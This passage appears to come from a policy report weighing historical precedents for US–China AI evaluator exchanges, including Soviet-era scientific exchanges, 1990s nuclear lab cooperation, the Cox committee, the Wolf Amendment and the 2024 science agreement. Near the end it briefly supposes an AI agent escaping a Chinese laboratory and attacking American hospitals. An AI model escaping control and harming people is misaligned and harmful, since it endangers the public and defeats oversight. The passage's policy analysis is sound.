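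The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for "very little" of the problem. None of the well-documented serious losses had involved such communication. Some visitors had abused their status by straying from their agreed subject, evading travel limits or, in one or two cases, clearly breaking the law. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

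The National Academies acknowledged that this evidence was weak. To prove harm, an analyst would have to trace a piece of information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon, and do so many times before drawing a general conclusion. The agencies had only recently begun to collect the data. They had also given priority to espionage and illegal trade, which were larger channels, so they might have missed losses through conversation.

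Screening may also explain part of the good result. Deutch and colleagues thought losses from personal contacts had been limited partly because the government had reviewed and changed proposed visits for many years. The panel's finding is therefore evidence for exchanges with screening, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened without COMEX.

The six also doubted the judgment of some intelligence officials, who considered it suspicious for a Soviet visitor to spend too long in the library or not be totally dedicated to the assigned project. The six wrote that, by that standard, most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses.

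The panel was most concerned about what it called know-how, the same tacit knowledge that Collins found among builders of gas lasers. *Improving the Current System*, a chapter of the National Academies report, calls long working relationships and apprenticeships the most effective potential channel for technology to leave the research community.

The National Academies recommended no limits on access to university research, or on communication about it, unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

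1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

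Where research met all four criteria but did not need to be secret, the panel accepted two mild restrictions. The government could bar citizens of particular countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also ask to see a paper when the author submitted it for publication and request changes within 60 days, but it could not order them.

The panel doubted that Inman's voluntary approach would work in many fields. Cryptographers already let the NSA review their papers, but they were a small group who understood why their work mattered to the military, and the NSA had experts who could judge the work. AI research has far more people and papers, so a similar arrangement would be hard to run.

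The panel also recommended that the host country choose at least half the visitors in the academies' program, because the Soviet academy was not sending enough of its best scientists. It wanted a clause allowing cancellation if the other side sent the wrong people or used the program for spying. For the IREX program, it proposed a formal agreement to exclude all militarily sensitive subjects.

### NSDD-189

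In September 1985 Reagan turned much of the panel's thinking into policy by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and says those results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controls on the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify them, which leaves little room for the vague restrictions that had annoyed MIT and Minnesota.

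Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the policy still applied, and the Pentagon did the same in 2010. It apparently remains in force. Later rules on disclosing foreign funding and joining talent recruitment programs restrict what researchers may do but do not change the definition of fundamental research.

The directive protects only part of an AI exchange. A CAISI paper on how to score tests looks like fundamental research, but a company's unpublished findings about its own model fall outside the directive, which expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work and industrial development. The directive also gives no one a right to meet foreign evaluators, because it concerns research results, not who attends meetings.

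### Applying the panel's conditions to AI evaluation

The panel's four conditions, like the marginal harm test, can be applied to individual subjects. The table applies the conditions to three subjects an American tester might discuss in Shenzhen.

| Condition | How to report scores | A published technique for raising hacking scores | An unpublished technique found while testing an unreleased American model for hacking |
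|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development, quick application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military use or production technique | No | Yes | Yes |
| Significant near-term military benefit | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| No less secure source | No | No | Probably |

Only the third subject plausibly meets all four conditions. The panel's approach would leave the first two subjects open, even though both belong to a fast-moving field with military uses. The panel's last condition needs some adjustment for China, because a Chinese laboratory may soon discover the technique itself.

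The panel's overall finding is harder to apply to AI because it was about universities. University scientists wanted to publish, so a Soviet visitor often learned things that would have been in a journal a year later. Much of the most valuable knowledge about AI belongs to companies that don't intend to publish it, and CAISI learns some of it by testing their models. A government tester is therefore more like an engineer at an American defense contractor than like Gololobov's hosts at Purdue. Soviet intelligence considered those contractors important but difficult targets.

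Another difference is speed, since a Chinese laboratory could try a new way of prompting a model within hours of learning about it. The panel was relaxed about basic science partly because any military benefit to Moscow would take years, and Moscow could probably get the same science elsewhere by then. The Soviet Union was also bad at using what it obtained. The National Academies noted in their later study that American companies needed great care and considerable time to copy their own products at a foreign factory, even with all the details and equipment.

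A two-day AI meeting looks safer than the Soviet exchanges in that it gives people little time to pick up know-how. The Farewell material is a reason not to rely too heavily on this, because Soviet collectors also obtained useful information at short events. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the Soviets had identified at least 35 scientific conferences around the world as possible sources for particular military projects. At a radar conference, Soviet military intelligence obtained improved circuit designs for satellites. By Soviet estimates, a handful of these conferences together saved about 100 person-years of work.

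That loss is real but small compared with the rest of the program. Two Soviet industries alone claimed to have saved more than 100,000 person-years between 1976 and 1980 by using Western technology from all sources. Both figures come from officials who had a reason to boast, and they don't cover exactly the same period. An AI workshop could also do more damage than the average radar conference if attendees knew about unreleased models and felt free to discuss them.

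## Nuclear laboratory exchanges with China and the sharing of weapon-safety devices

In the 1990s, scientists from the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories met to compare ways of guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control treaties. These meetings are probably the closest precedent for an exchange between AI evaluators, because scientists from rival weapons programs tried to discuss safety without helping each other design better weapons. The meetings stopped in 1999 amid a spy scandal, although nobody has publicly shown that anyone leaked a secret through them.

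### How the laboratories began to cooperate

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, traces the nuclear exchanges to the late 1970s, when the laboratory first showed Chinese delegations its unclassified research. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist whose ties to China's weapons program were then little known. In 1990 Yang arranged for five Americans to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site and several weapons institutes. Three of the five worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

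In October 1994, Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, in Sichuan province, home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. He found the Chinese scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. But he didn't know that the academy was testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, build trust, and eventually discuss weapon safety. But US officials worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. They also wanted China to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, and Chinese scientists had little experience of arms control. The State Department therefore approved a program limited at first to arms control and nonproliferation.

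### What the scientists worked on

Nancy Prindle managed the China programs at Sandia National Laboratories. According to her paper *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), the American participants came from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the academy in Mianyang, joined by the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which did civilian nuclear research. Each country paid its own costs.

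Some of the work was on detecting secret nuclear tests. Livermore, Los Alamos and a Beijing institute of the academy compared computer models that trace airborne material back to its source. In 1996 the Americans also proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining, so that analysts wouldn't mistake a mine blast for a nuclear explosion. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because it feared the data would help others calculate how powerful those tests had been. American critics now make the same kind of counterintelligence objection to exchanges on AI.

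At a workshop in August 1997, Americans explained how US weapons scientists help their government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen people traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new nuclear export rules the same week, so the workshop can't have inspired them, but it showed the academy how its own experts might help apply them.

The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing of how to protect and track nuclear material. A country has to keep thieves from reaching its plutonium and uranium, notice if someone moves any, and regularly measure whether any is missing. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, real nuclear material, and instruments that measure it by counting neutrons. The Americans provided intrusion sensors, a computer to display alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries worked together on the specifications, and the demonstration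 opened on 21 July 1998.

### Seven risks and four layers of control

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on the program, describes its security in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The book, edited by Michael May of Stanford University, is a reply to the congressional investigation that preceded the program's collapse. Di Capua lists seven risks that the organizers recognized from the start:

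- The meetings could provide a setting for espionage.
- Participants could pass on technology or know-how in breach of export laws.
- Scientists could discuss a subject before the US government had agreed on its policy.
- Unapproved discussions could confuse official negotiations.
- A mishap could end the program or a scientist's career.
- A security mistake could lead to accusations of spying.
- The academy could use the meetings to pick out technologies and experts to target.

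The last of these is the talent-spotting objection, so American officials took it seriously decades before anyone applied it to AI evaluators.

In response, the organizers added four layers of control to the laboratories' ordinary security. A group from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the arms control agency approved each subject. A steering committee with one member from each laboratory supervised the work. Counterintelligence staff at the laboratories checked visitors' backgrounds, taught Americans to recognize attempts to elicit information in conversation, briefed them before each trip and debriefed them afterwards. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve every visit to China.

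American delegations brought their own interpreters, traveled as a group and booked their own hotels. They spoke English at meetings even if they knew Chinese. The laboratories kept Chinese visitors out of areas where staff did classified work, except for courtesy calls at the director's office.

Hecker complains that the bureaucracy around these controls was stifling and that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because it couldn't follow up on the research they had discussed in 1994. The program was small. At its peak it funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, so it offered fewer opportunities for leaks than the thousands of annual Soviet visits did.

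Di Capua concludes that none of the discussions came close to information that could have helped China's weapons program. That is plausible given their subjects, but the detailed accounts come from people with a stake in the exchanges. Prindle managed part of them, Di Capua helped write a bilingual guide for the demonstration, and Hecker had proposed the cooperation.

### What the Cox committee alleged

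In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry only in October. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the final report unanimously, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Cox Report* (1999). They issued a Top Secret version on 3 January 1999, and a censored version followed in May. About 35 of the report's roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons.

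The committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. According to Johnston and colleagues, the committee also portrayed the laboratory exchanges as a pipeline for nuclear secrets and treated nearly every Chinese visitor as a potential spy. But it didn't connect any specific theft to an open scientific exchange.

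The public evidence for the thefts came mainly from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995 and supplied a Chinese document containing information about the W-88, a compact warhead carried by American submarines. The program's workshops began only in 1996, so they can't have been the source of that information. The timing doesn't rule out the meetings between scientists from the two weapons programs in the 1980s, which were much less supervised.

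The case of Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, supports the critics. In a 1997 guilty plea, he admitted that he had disclosed classified research on laser fusion to Chinese scientists during a visit to China in 1985. He was not involved in the program of the 1990s, but he told foreign colleagues too much in conversation, which is what critics of an AI exchange fear.

In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported on the intelligence agencies' damage assessment. As Hecker summarizes it, the panel found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88. This had probably helped China develop future weapons faster by showing designers where to concentrate. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones, and saw no effect yet on China's deployed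 missiles.

That assessment was more cautious than the Cox committee's, but it still listed conversations with foreign scientists and conferences among the sources of Chinese progress, along with espionage, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research. The agencies could not tell how much each had contributed. The Jeremiah panel noted the possible value of laboratory contacts for safety and nonproliferation, and recommended a separate study of what the United States gained and lost from them. Hecker says that Washington ignored this advice.

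The Stanford group criticized the Cox committee's evidence in more detail. It found factual errors, such as a claim that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. It also objected that readers couldn't tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from public sources or its own work. These criticisms of the published evidence are persuasive, but the group acknowledged that some of the committee's justification may have remained classified.

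### The case against Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee.

Prosecutors indicted Lee nine months later for transferring large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer. They didn't charge him with giving it to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail by arguing that his release would endanger the nuclear balance. The case collapsed in 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge released him with an apology. The New York Times later admitted that its coverage had trusted government sources too much.

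Hecker thinks the espionage accusations against Lee remain unproven, but he calls Lee's security violations "egregious" and says they went on for years. The case is good evidence that Los Alamos protected its computers badly, but it provides almost no evidence about the exchange program, since Lee didn't need to meet Chinese scientists to copy files at his own laboratory.

### How the program ended and what came back

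China began canceling activities in February 1999, before newspapers drew attention to Lee. The test-site institute postponed a new project on seismic monitoring, the subject it had refused to discuss in 1996. The atomic energy institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence would inflame passions further.

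American officials and members of Congress also discouraged further contact. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 required the Energy Department to review the background of anyone from a "sensitive" country, including China, before admitting them to nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories. It also suspended such visits until officials certified that security was adequate, although the energy secretary could grant waivers. These restrictions targeted foreign visitors, even though the only laboratory employee prosecuted in the scandal was an American citizen with authorized access.

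By 2004 relations had improved, and Hecker tried to revive the program. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, was in favor. But Qian Shaojun, the general responsible for China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons laboratories' parent agency, could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, because the Cox committee had convinced too many of them that it wasn't.

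Qian's insistence was partly personal. Many Chinese people, apparently including relatives of the scientists, had believed the committee's claim that their country's bombs depended on stolen designs. The accusations had humiliated the scientists, and Washington now needed their consent.

Civilian cooperation recovered much better. Los Alamos led another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in May 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and they later cooperated on a nuclear security training center that opened in 2016. The weapons academy mostly stayed out of this work, so Hecker can't tell how many of the better practices reached China's weapons sites. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang was still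 urging the two countries to resume laboratory exchanges, starting with less sensitive activities.

Hecker found Russian sources describing how the Chinese academy had also cooperated with Russia's weapons institutes from the early 1990s onward. This cooperation focused on science relevant to nuclear weapons and seems to have included little about securing nuclear material. After the American program ended, China still had access to foreign weapons scientists, but no longer to those who most wanted to discuss safety.

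### Coded locks for the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. A government that fears a rival's weapons has reason to want locks on them, because a rogue officer or a thief might otherwise set one off. The United States shared lock technology with the Soviet Union for that reason. Elmgren's RAND commentary doesn't specify what the Soviets received, which matters because explaining why a weapon needs a lock reveals much less than handing over the lock's design.

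Chinese scientists asked for similar help in 1982. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who was visiting Lop Nur as a private citizen, took their request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very shortsighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping countries acquire nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and the treaty counts China as an existing one. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with locks from Russia, in which case the main effect of the refusal was that Russia supplied the help instead of the United States.

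American officials refused Pakistan for a different reason. They feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. Elmgren's worry about safety work and Chinese military AI follows the same reasoning.

He draws a more hopeful lesson from the Soviet case. American and Soviet experts had a history of contact, which made it easier to share the locks. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favor it. He therefore wants American and Chinese AI specialists to get to know each other now, in case their governments need to cooperate quickly later.

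The Chinese case only partly supports his argument. In 1982, as he would expect, American and Chinese weapons scientists barely knew one another. By 1994 they had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and the Chinese had expressed interest in working on weapon safety. Familiarity between the experts had made cooperation possible, but the US government's distrust still kept weapon safety out of the program.

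The subject of an exchange also matters. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive at a single point won't produce a significant nuclear explosion. Hecker's team believed that China's warheads lacked this protection. An American could probably explain how to manage a lock's codes without discussing the warhead, but advice on one-point safety would be advice on how to design the warhead.

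### What the record offers each side

Supporters of an AI exchange can fairly say that US and Chinese weapons scientists worked together under close supervision for about three years without any publicly known loss of secrets. The rules those scientists followed would suit a CAISI delegation with few changes. Supporters can add that the program made progress with a nervous Chinese institute, which went from refusing seismic work to planning it in two years.

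Critics can reply that the program succeeded by staying away from weapon design. Vault locks have little to do with warhead physics, but a hacking test can also serve as training material. The program is therefore a much better precedent for a session on reporting scores or incidents than for one on capability elicitation.

Critics could draw another argument from Hecker's account, though he doesn't make it himself. He believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, chose problems and tied experiments to computer models. The Chinese academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Chinese AI institutes might likewise learn more from how CAISI organizes its work than from any single test. CAISI would find that hard to hide from visitors, although much of it is public and the Chinese academy kept improving for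 decades after the American meetings stopped.

Both sides should expect a scandal unrelated to the exchange. If an engineer stole the weights of an American model a week before evaluators were due to meet in Shenzhen, members of Congress would probably demand that the meeting be canceled, and Beijing might cancel first to avoid embarrassment, as it did in 1999. American participants of Chinese descent would be especially exposed to suspicion.

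An exchange would be more likely to survive if the two governments recorded, while relations were still good, what each meeting covered and what each side gained. In 2004 a short statement of that kind could have restarted the nuclear laboratory exchanges, but by then nobody in Washington would sign it.

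## Banning contact or narrowing it: the Wolf Amendment and the US–China science agreement

After the spy scandal of 1999, Congress restricted Chinese visitors to the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2011 it went further and barred NASA and the White House science office from working one-to-one with China on any subject. This is a categorical exclusion, a rule that bars a whole class of contact unless officials obtain an exception. In December 2024 the Biden administration chose a milder remedy for the main US–China science agreement, a scoped renewal that kept it in force but reduced the subjects and institutions covered. Either could serve as a model for an AI exchange, and the 2011 ban already binds the White House science office, which may want to take part.

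### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, put the ban into an April 2011 spending law. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*, Wolf had long opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses, so the ban was not only about spying.

Under the Wolf Amendment, NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) may not use their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies. The ban also covers planning such work, but it doesn't cover multilateral projects, so NASA can work with Chinese scientists if other countries genuinely take part.

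The ban is a condition on annual spending, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The fiscal 2026 text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), still names OSTP. A fiscal 2027 spending bill before Congress would repeat the wording.

To get an exception, NASA or OSTP must consult the FBI, then certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that agency staff won't knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the FBI and the congressional appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and date. The text doesn't require the committees or the FBI to approve it.

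NASA used this exception in late 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to borrow lunar samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission. This was an easy case, because the rocks and most of the new information would come to the United States. In April 2025 China approved sample loans to Brown University and Stony Brook University.

It isn't publicly clear how often agencies seek exceptions. The Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP* reports that Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley had to ask the FBI for the number and outcomes of requests since fiscal 2015.

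### The $3,500 violation

On 6 May 2011, three weeks after the ban became law, OSTP's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister, Wan Gang, in Washington to discuss innovation policy. One American aim was to persuade China to drop discriminatory rules on procurement and intellectual property. Two days later, OSTP hosted a dinner for Chinese dignitaries, and Holdren then spoke at a larger dialogue convened by the Treasury and State departments. OSTP put its costs for the week at $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

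Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, whether this was legal. *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011), testimony by a GAO lawyer, explains why GAO decided it wasn't. GAO found that OSTP had violated the ban and therefore also the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't made available. OSTP didn't deny doing what the ban prohibited, but argued that the ban was unconstitutional.

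The Justice Department agreed with OSTP. Its *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) argues that the president alone conducts diplomacy and chooses who represents the country, so Congress can't use a spending condition to keep those representatives out of talks. GAO declined to consider the argument because constitutional questions belong to the courts, and it knew of no court that had ruled on the ban.

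Congress could also respond by cutting OSTP's budget. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reports that House appropriators, citing OSTP's "disregard" for the ban, approved a bill that July that would give it $3 million, less than half of the $6.6 million it had received the year before. A president can probably still send the science office to meet Chinese officials, but Congress may later reduce the office's funding.

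This dispute matters for the AI dialogue because Kratsios is OSTP's current director. Putting Bessent's Treasury in charge doesn't remove the problem, since the Treasury helped lead one of the dialogues that got OSTP into trouble in 2011. If Kratsios's staff wrote briefing papers for a meeting in Shenzhen, GAO would probably count their time as prohibited spending. Because Congress later added the exception, OSTP could now take part legally, but it would have to certify that its role in the talks posed no risk.

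CAISI is in a better position because the ban doesn't name the Commerce Department. Commerce only has to give the appropriations committees a quarterly report on its employees' official trips to China and their purpose. But the same act funds Commerce, so Congress could extend the ban to CAISI by adding a few words.

### What the ban has achieved

Since the 2011 ban, China has landed a probe on the far side of the Moon (2019), finished its own space station (2022) and brought back the first samples from the far side (2024). We can't tell from this how much faster its space program might have progressed with NASA's help, and the United States had already kept China out of the International Space Station before the ban. But refusing to cooperate did not stop a well-funded program, and American scientists later asked to borrow lunar samples from China.

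The ban has also been hard to enforce. In May 2026, the House Select Committee on China announced that investigators had identified hundreds of NASA-supported papers that potentially violated it (*Select Committee Releases Report on NASA’s Research Security and Enforcement*, 2026). Moolenaar said NASA had cooperated with the review and was already improving its checks.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), the committee's staff got this result by searching papers published since 2015 for Chinese co-authors and acknowledgments of NASA funding. They treated a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

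Some matches may be innocent, as when a Chinese scientist does the research at an American university, takes a job in China, and lists both employers when the paper comes out. The law firm, whose advice is aimed at research institutions, also notes that NASA's guidebook didn't count Chinese universities as "China" until February 2021, and that the amendment's wording doesn't directly support that interpretation. The committee described NASA's guidance as clear but listed several gray areas, including nominally multilateral projects that are bilateral in substance.

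Fifteen years after the Wolf Amendment passed, lawyers still disagree about which institutions count as China and which projects count as bilateral. The law is much less clear than one might expect of a ban on contact, which should be easier to enforce than a limit on subjects because an auditor can count meetings but can't monitor private conversations.

### The science agreement and its renewal

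President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. Like the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, it is a framework for more specific arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. The agreement makes OSTP responsible for coordinating the American side, a task on which Congress has barred OSTP from spending money since 2011.

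The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The two governments extended it for six months at a time while they negotiated new terms, but it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December, officials in Beijing signed a five-year renewal. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, dates the renewal from 27 August, so it runs until August 2029.

The renewed agreement covers only cooperation between government bodies, whereas earlier versions also encouraged contact between universities. It is limited to basic research. A State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example, and Lan adds climate, oceans, influenza and air quality. The State Department says the agreement doesn't support the development of critical and emerging technologies. Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect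 security threats* reports that these technologies include ones related to AI and quantum computing.

Other new terms protect researchers and data. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an article from the Washington research organization CSIS, quotes a clause that neither government "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" people because of their work under the agreement, or stop them from leaving the country. "Should" is weaker than "shall", which governments use for firm obligations. A new annex calls for openness and reciprocity in sharing data, but agencies can choose whether to use it.

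### Arguments about the renewal

Moolenaar objected mainly to the timing, complaining that a renewal in the Biden administration's last days was meant to constrain the next administration (quoted in McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

Other critics argue, more convincingly, that China gained more from the agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from joint projects and that China had exploited without commercial benefit to the United States. Some American companies also complained that a ten-year clean energy program, with more than 1,000 American participants, had helped Chinese electric vehicle makers. The 2024 limits address this criticism fairly well, because basic research on earthquakes or air quality produces few products to sell.

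Defenders mostly cite health research. In their CSIS article, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy credit joint work with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine. They also argue that cooperation lets American scientists see what their Chinese counterparts are doing. But critics cite flu research too, because China has reportedly withheld virus samples that American vaccine makers needed. American AI testers could have the same trouble with a Chinese laboratory that attended every session but shared no results.

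Some supporters of cooperation think the renewal was too narrow. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, criticizes the agreement for leaving out the private sector, whose researchers are often more exposed than government scientists. It also notes that the English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text mistranslates "regulations" as a word for a lower grade of rule. The blog's author fears that Chinese agencies could use such rules to weaken the protection of foreign inventions, but he still thinks a weak agreement is better than none. An AI agreement could have similar problems if its English and Chinese terms for "evaluation" or "incident" differed in meaning.

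There is little evidence yet of how well the new terms work. The State Department published the text in April 2025, and within weeks press reports suggested that the department would close the office responsible for such agreements. Seligsohn and Kennedy described cooperation between the two governments as still highly constrained, which they blamed on wider export controls, cuts to American research funding, and a new rule that stops recipients of National Institutes of Health grants from sharing the money with foreign partners. If hardly anyone uses the agreement, the absence of a scandal is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

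The agreement leaves out AI, but the two governments still set up the AI dialogue, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as a separate outcome of the September state visit. A narrow agreement can thus leave a sensitive subject for later, when the governments may be able to negotiate suitable terms.

### New limits in Congress

The main current proposal would ban research with particular institutions instead of the whole country. Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act on 14 May 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, it would bar anyone working under a federal research award from doing research with organizations on a US government restricted list or with their affiliates. In an October report, the House Select Committee on China defended the bill and responded to common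 arguments against such limits.

In March 2025, the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. The SIRA Act could therefore affect AI evaluation. Under the bill, an American professor probably could not run a joint test with the academy while working on a federal grant. The bill would probably not stop CAISI's staff from meeting the academy, because they are government employees and don't work under research awards.

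Congress has also tried to oversee agreements without banning them. The House passed the *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024*, which would have required the administration to notify Congress before signing or renewing a science agreement with China, but the bill didn't become law. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2003 had gone further by requiring the State, Defense and Commerce departments and the CIA to report every two years on how the 1979 agreement benefited China's economy and armed forces, including through technology transfer. Congress repealed that requirement in 2016. A similar report on the AI dialogue would give critics and supporters some evidence to argue about, especially if it also covered what the United States had learned.

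### Applying both models to AI evaluators

Suppose CAISI wants to spend two days in Shenzhen with testers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The table compares a Wolf-style ban that covers CAISI with an AI agreement that, like the 2024 renewal, lists permitted subjects and leaves out sensitive ones. The renewal's exact terms wouldn't work because they exclude AI.

| Activity | Wolf-style ban | Agreement limited by subject |
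|---|---|---|
| Comparing ways to report scores | Only after certification and 30 days' notice | Allowed |
| Explaining an unpublished way to raise hacking scores | Forbidden, because nobody could honestly certify "no risk" | Forbidden |
| Making an urgent call about an AI accident | Forbidden without 30 days' notice | Allowed if the agreement lists incidents |
| Talking at a meeting of a dozen countries | Generally allowed | Needs separate rules |
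| Holding a private workshop without government staff or money | Not covered | Not covered |

A ban would give the MSS fewer chances to meet American testers and would keep undisciplined delegates from saying too much in official meetings. It wouldn't affect job offers or distillation. It might also move conversations to large international conferences, where CAISI would have less control over whom its staff met.

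Planned meetings could comply with the 30-day rule. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold the next round in November, which left enough time to send Congress an agenda. But the rule would severely impair the incident channel. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American hospitals, CAISI couldn't wait a month before asking its Chinese counterpart how to stop it.

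The "no risk" standard is also too strict. Even a talk about published test scores reveals who is giving it, so a cautious official might refuse to certify anything. The marginal harm test would be better. The rest of the exception procedure is worth copying, because officials who have to send the FBI an agenda and a list of participants must at least decide what to discuss.

An agreement limited by subject would fit the evidence better, since the harm from an exchange depends so much on what people discuss, but it would be harder to write. Excluding "critical and emerging technologies" wouldn't work because AI is one of them, and a rule against "developing" AI would be ambiguous because developers can train models on tests. The agreement would have to exclude specific information, such as the contents of biological tests and unpublished findings about unreleased American models.

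Limiting the agreement to government bodies would keep out engineers from American AI companies, who know many of the most valuable secrets. But Chinese officials would have to decide whether a state-backed institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as a government body. If it didn't, the Americans might end up explaining test methods to diplomats, as they did in Geneva in 2024.

A list of safe subjects could also be out of date before anyone signed it. The United States and China renewed their science agreement more than 15 months after it was first due to expire, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The two governments could keep the agreement short and each approve the agenda before every meeting.

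Banning all contact makes more sense for a single counterpart than for a whole country. For example, Americans who met with CNITSEC, the MSS's evaluation center, would be meeting an intelligence service whatever subject they discussed.

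## Whether the United States would learn more than it reveals

Even a tightly limited agenda would give something away, so Washington needs a reason to accept the loss. Supporters of an exchange can argue that the United States would come out ahead. Their case has three premises:

1. Americans publish most of their testing methods, while Chinese institutions publish few of theirs.
2. A meeting would therefore tell the Americans more that they didn't already know.
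3. Advice that makes Chinese models safer also protects Americans.

The third premise could justify an exchange even if the other two are false, because a country can benefit from teaching a rival something without learning anything in return. For example, Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for coded locks on nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when the locks were simple enough to explain without exposing sensitive weapons information.

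### How much each side already publishes

The first premise is only partly true. Chinese laboratories can read American and allied testing guides and download Britain's testing software, but the US government began classifying its most important hacking tests in June 2026.

Chinese institutions also publish more than the premise suggests. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released long reports on its own tests, and MacCarthy says a Chinese technical advisory committee has published a realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models. CAISI can also test many Chinese models without permission, and it publishes some of the results.

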